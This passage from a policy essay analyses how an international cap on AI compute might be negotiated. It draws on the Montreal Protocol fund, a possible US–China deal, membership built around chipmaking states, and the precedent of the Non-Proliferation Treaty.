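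India and China had reasons besides money to join the Montreal Protocol. The protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out would have become inconvenient, and chemical companies were bringing substitutes to market. Nobody can say how many countries the protocol's fund would have attracted on its own, but India and China had held out for financial help and joined soon after they got it.

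The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is a better model for compensating countries that own little compute than for compensating the largest owners. The fund paid countries that might later have become large users of ozone-depleting chemicals, and it has needed only a few billion dollars over more than three decades. Engineers could also check the cost of converting to substitutes. The United States, the largest producer, needed no payment because it expected to gain from the protocol anyway. Under a compute cap, the largest owner might be the one asking for money, and most of its loss would be forgone profits that nobody could verify.

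Delays are also riskier with chips than with refrigerants. Suppose latecomers hold 1 percent of the world's AI compute and the cap gives them five years' grace. If their stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently has, they would have more than the whole world has today. Even if it only doubled each year, they would have about a third of today's total. The ozone delay was safe because only countries with low consumption qualified, and a grace period for compute would need a similar ceiling. A latecomer might accept one fairly readily. India, for example, could enlarge its national pool tenfold and still have only about 3 percent of the chips that Epoch AI counted.

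### A small deal or a broad one

If payments are hard to arrange among many states, negotiators could start with a few. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI compute, so a treaty between the two would immediately cover most of it. MIRI thinks worldwide adoption is unnecessary but considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. It expects the United States and China to bring in the others fairly easily, because most depend heavily on trade and technology from one or both.

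At 2.6-fold growth a year, the remaining 10 percent of chips, held by outsiders, would outnumber the 90 percent now in American and Chinese hands within about two years and four months. A two-power deal therefore depends on controlling new chips. MIRI counts on outsiders' old chips wearing out once those countries cannot buy replacements.

It also describes the risks of partial membership. A small number of researchers can advance frontier AI, so a country outside the agreement would gain a lot if even a few moved there. Member states might secretly do forbidden research in such a country. Companies bound by the rules would lose business to foreign rivals that were not, and would lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement or leave it. Small countries also have good reason to join late, because monitoring costs most when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work.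 MIRI wants the large economies to bear those early costs, which amounts to a transfer from owners to non-owners.

The smallest workable group needs the states that control the chipmaking steps and probably the Gulf hosts, which brings it to around eight: the United States, China, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Including Taiwan would be difficult because Beijing would not accept it as a sovereign party, though there is a precedent in Taiwan joining the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". The group would contain most of the largest public stakes, but also states with very small ones, such as the Netherlands. It would therefore be more useful to distinguish members from non-members by their control over chips and chipmaking than by their public investment.

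A broad agreement could still come first if it required little. Economists have found that coalitions can grow when members settle for modest targets, because members then gain less by leaving. A cap on training runs at the size of Grok 4's might attract a hundred signatures, while a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might attract far fewer. But looser limits protect less, and someone who expects superintelligence within a few years would think the time spent negotiating them was wasted.

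The compensation a state needs also depends on how much it fears superintelligence. In the example, if A came to value the cap at 60 instead of 40, it would sign without compensation. MIRI makes this point by comparing a halt to a wartime alliance, noting that the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual output at the peak. It imagines a world in which one superpower is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In such a world, the two could agree quickly and with few side payments.

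Wartime alliances also last only as long as the threat, as MIRI says. Their members start arguing about the peace while the fighting continues, as they did in 1944 at Bretton Woods, where they designed the postwar financial system. States outside a two-power cap would likewise want to negotiate who decides when the cap ends and who may then build what, but the two powers have little reason to include those states unless they need something from them.

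The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that the leading states could agree on a draft first and then bargain with the rest. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee of mostly smaller states. Over the following months, those states won a promise of disarmament negotiations and a 25-year term instead of an indefinite one. They had this leverage because the treaty was meant to stop them from building bombs and was pointless without their signatures. Most non-investor states would have less leverage over a compute cap, at least until they had more chips.
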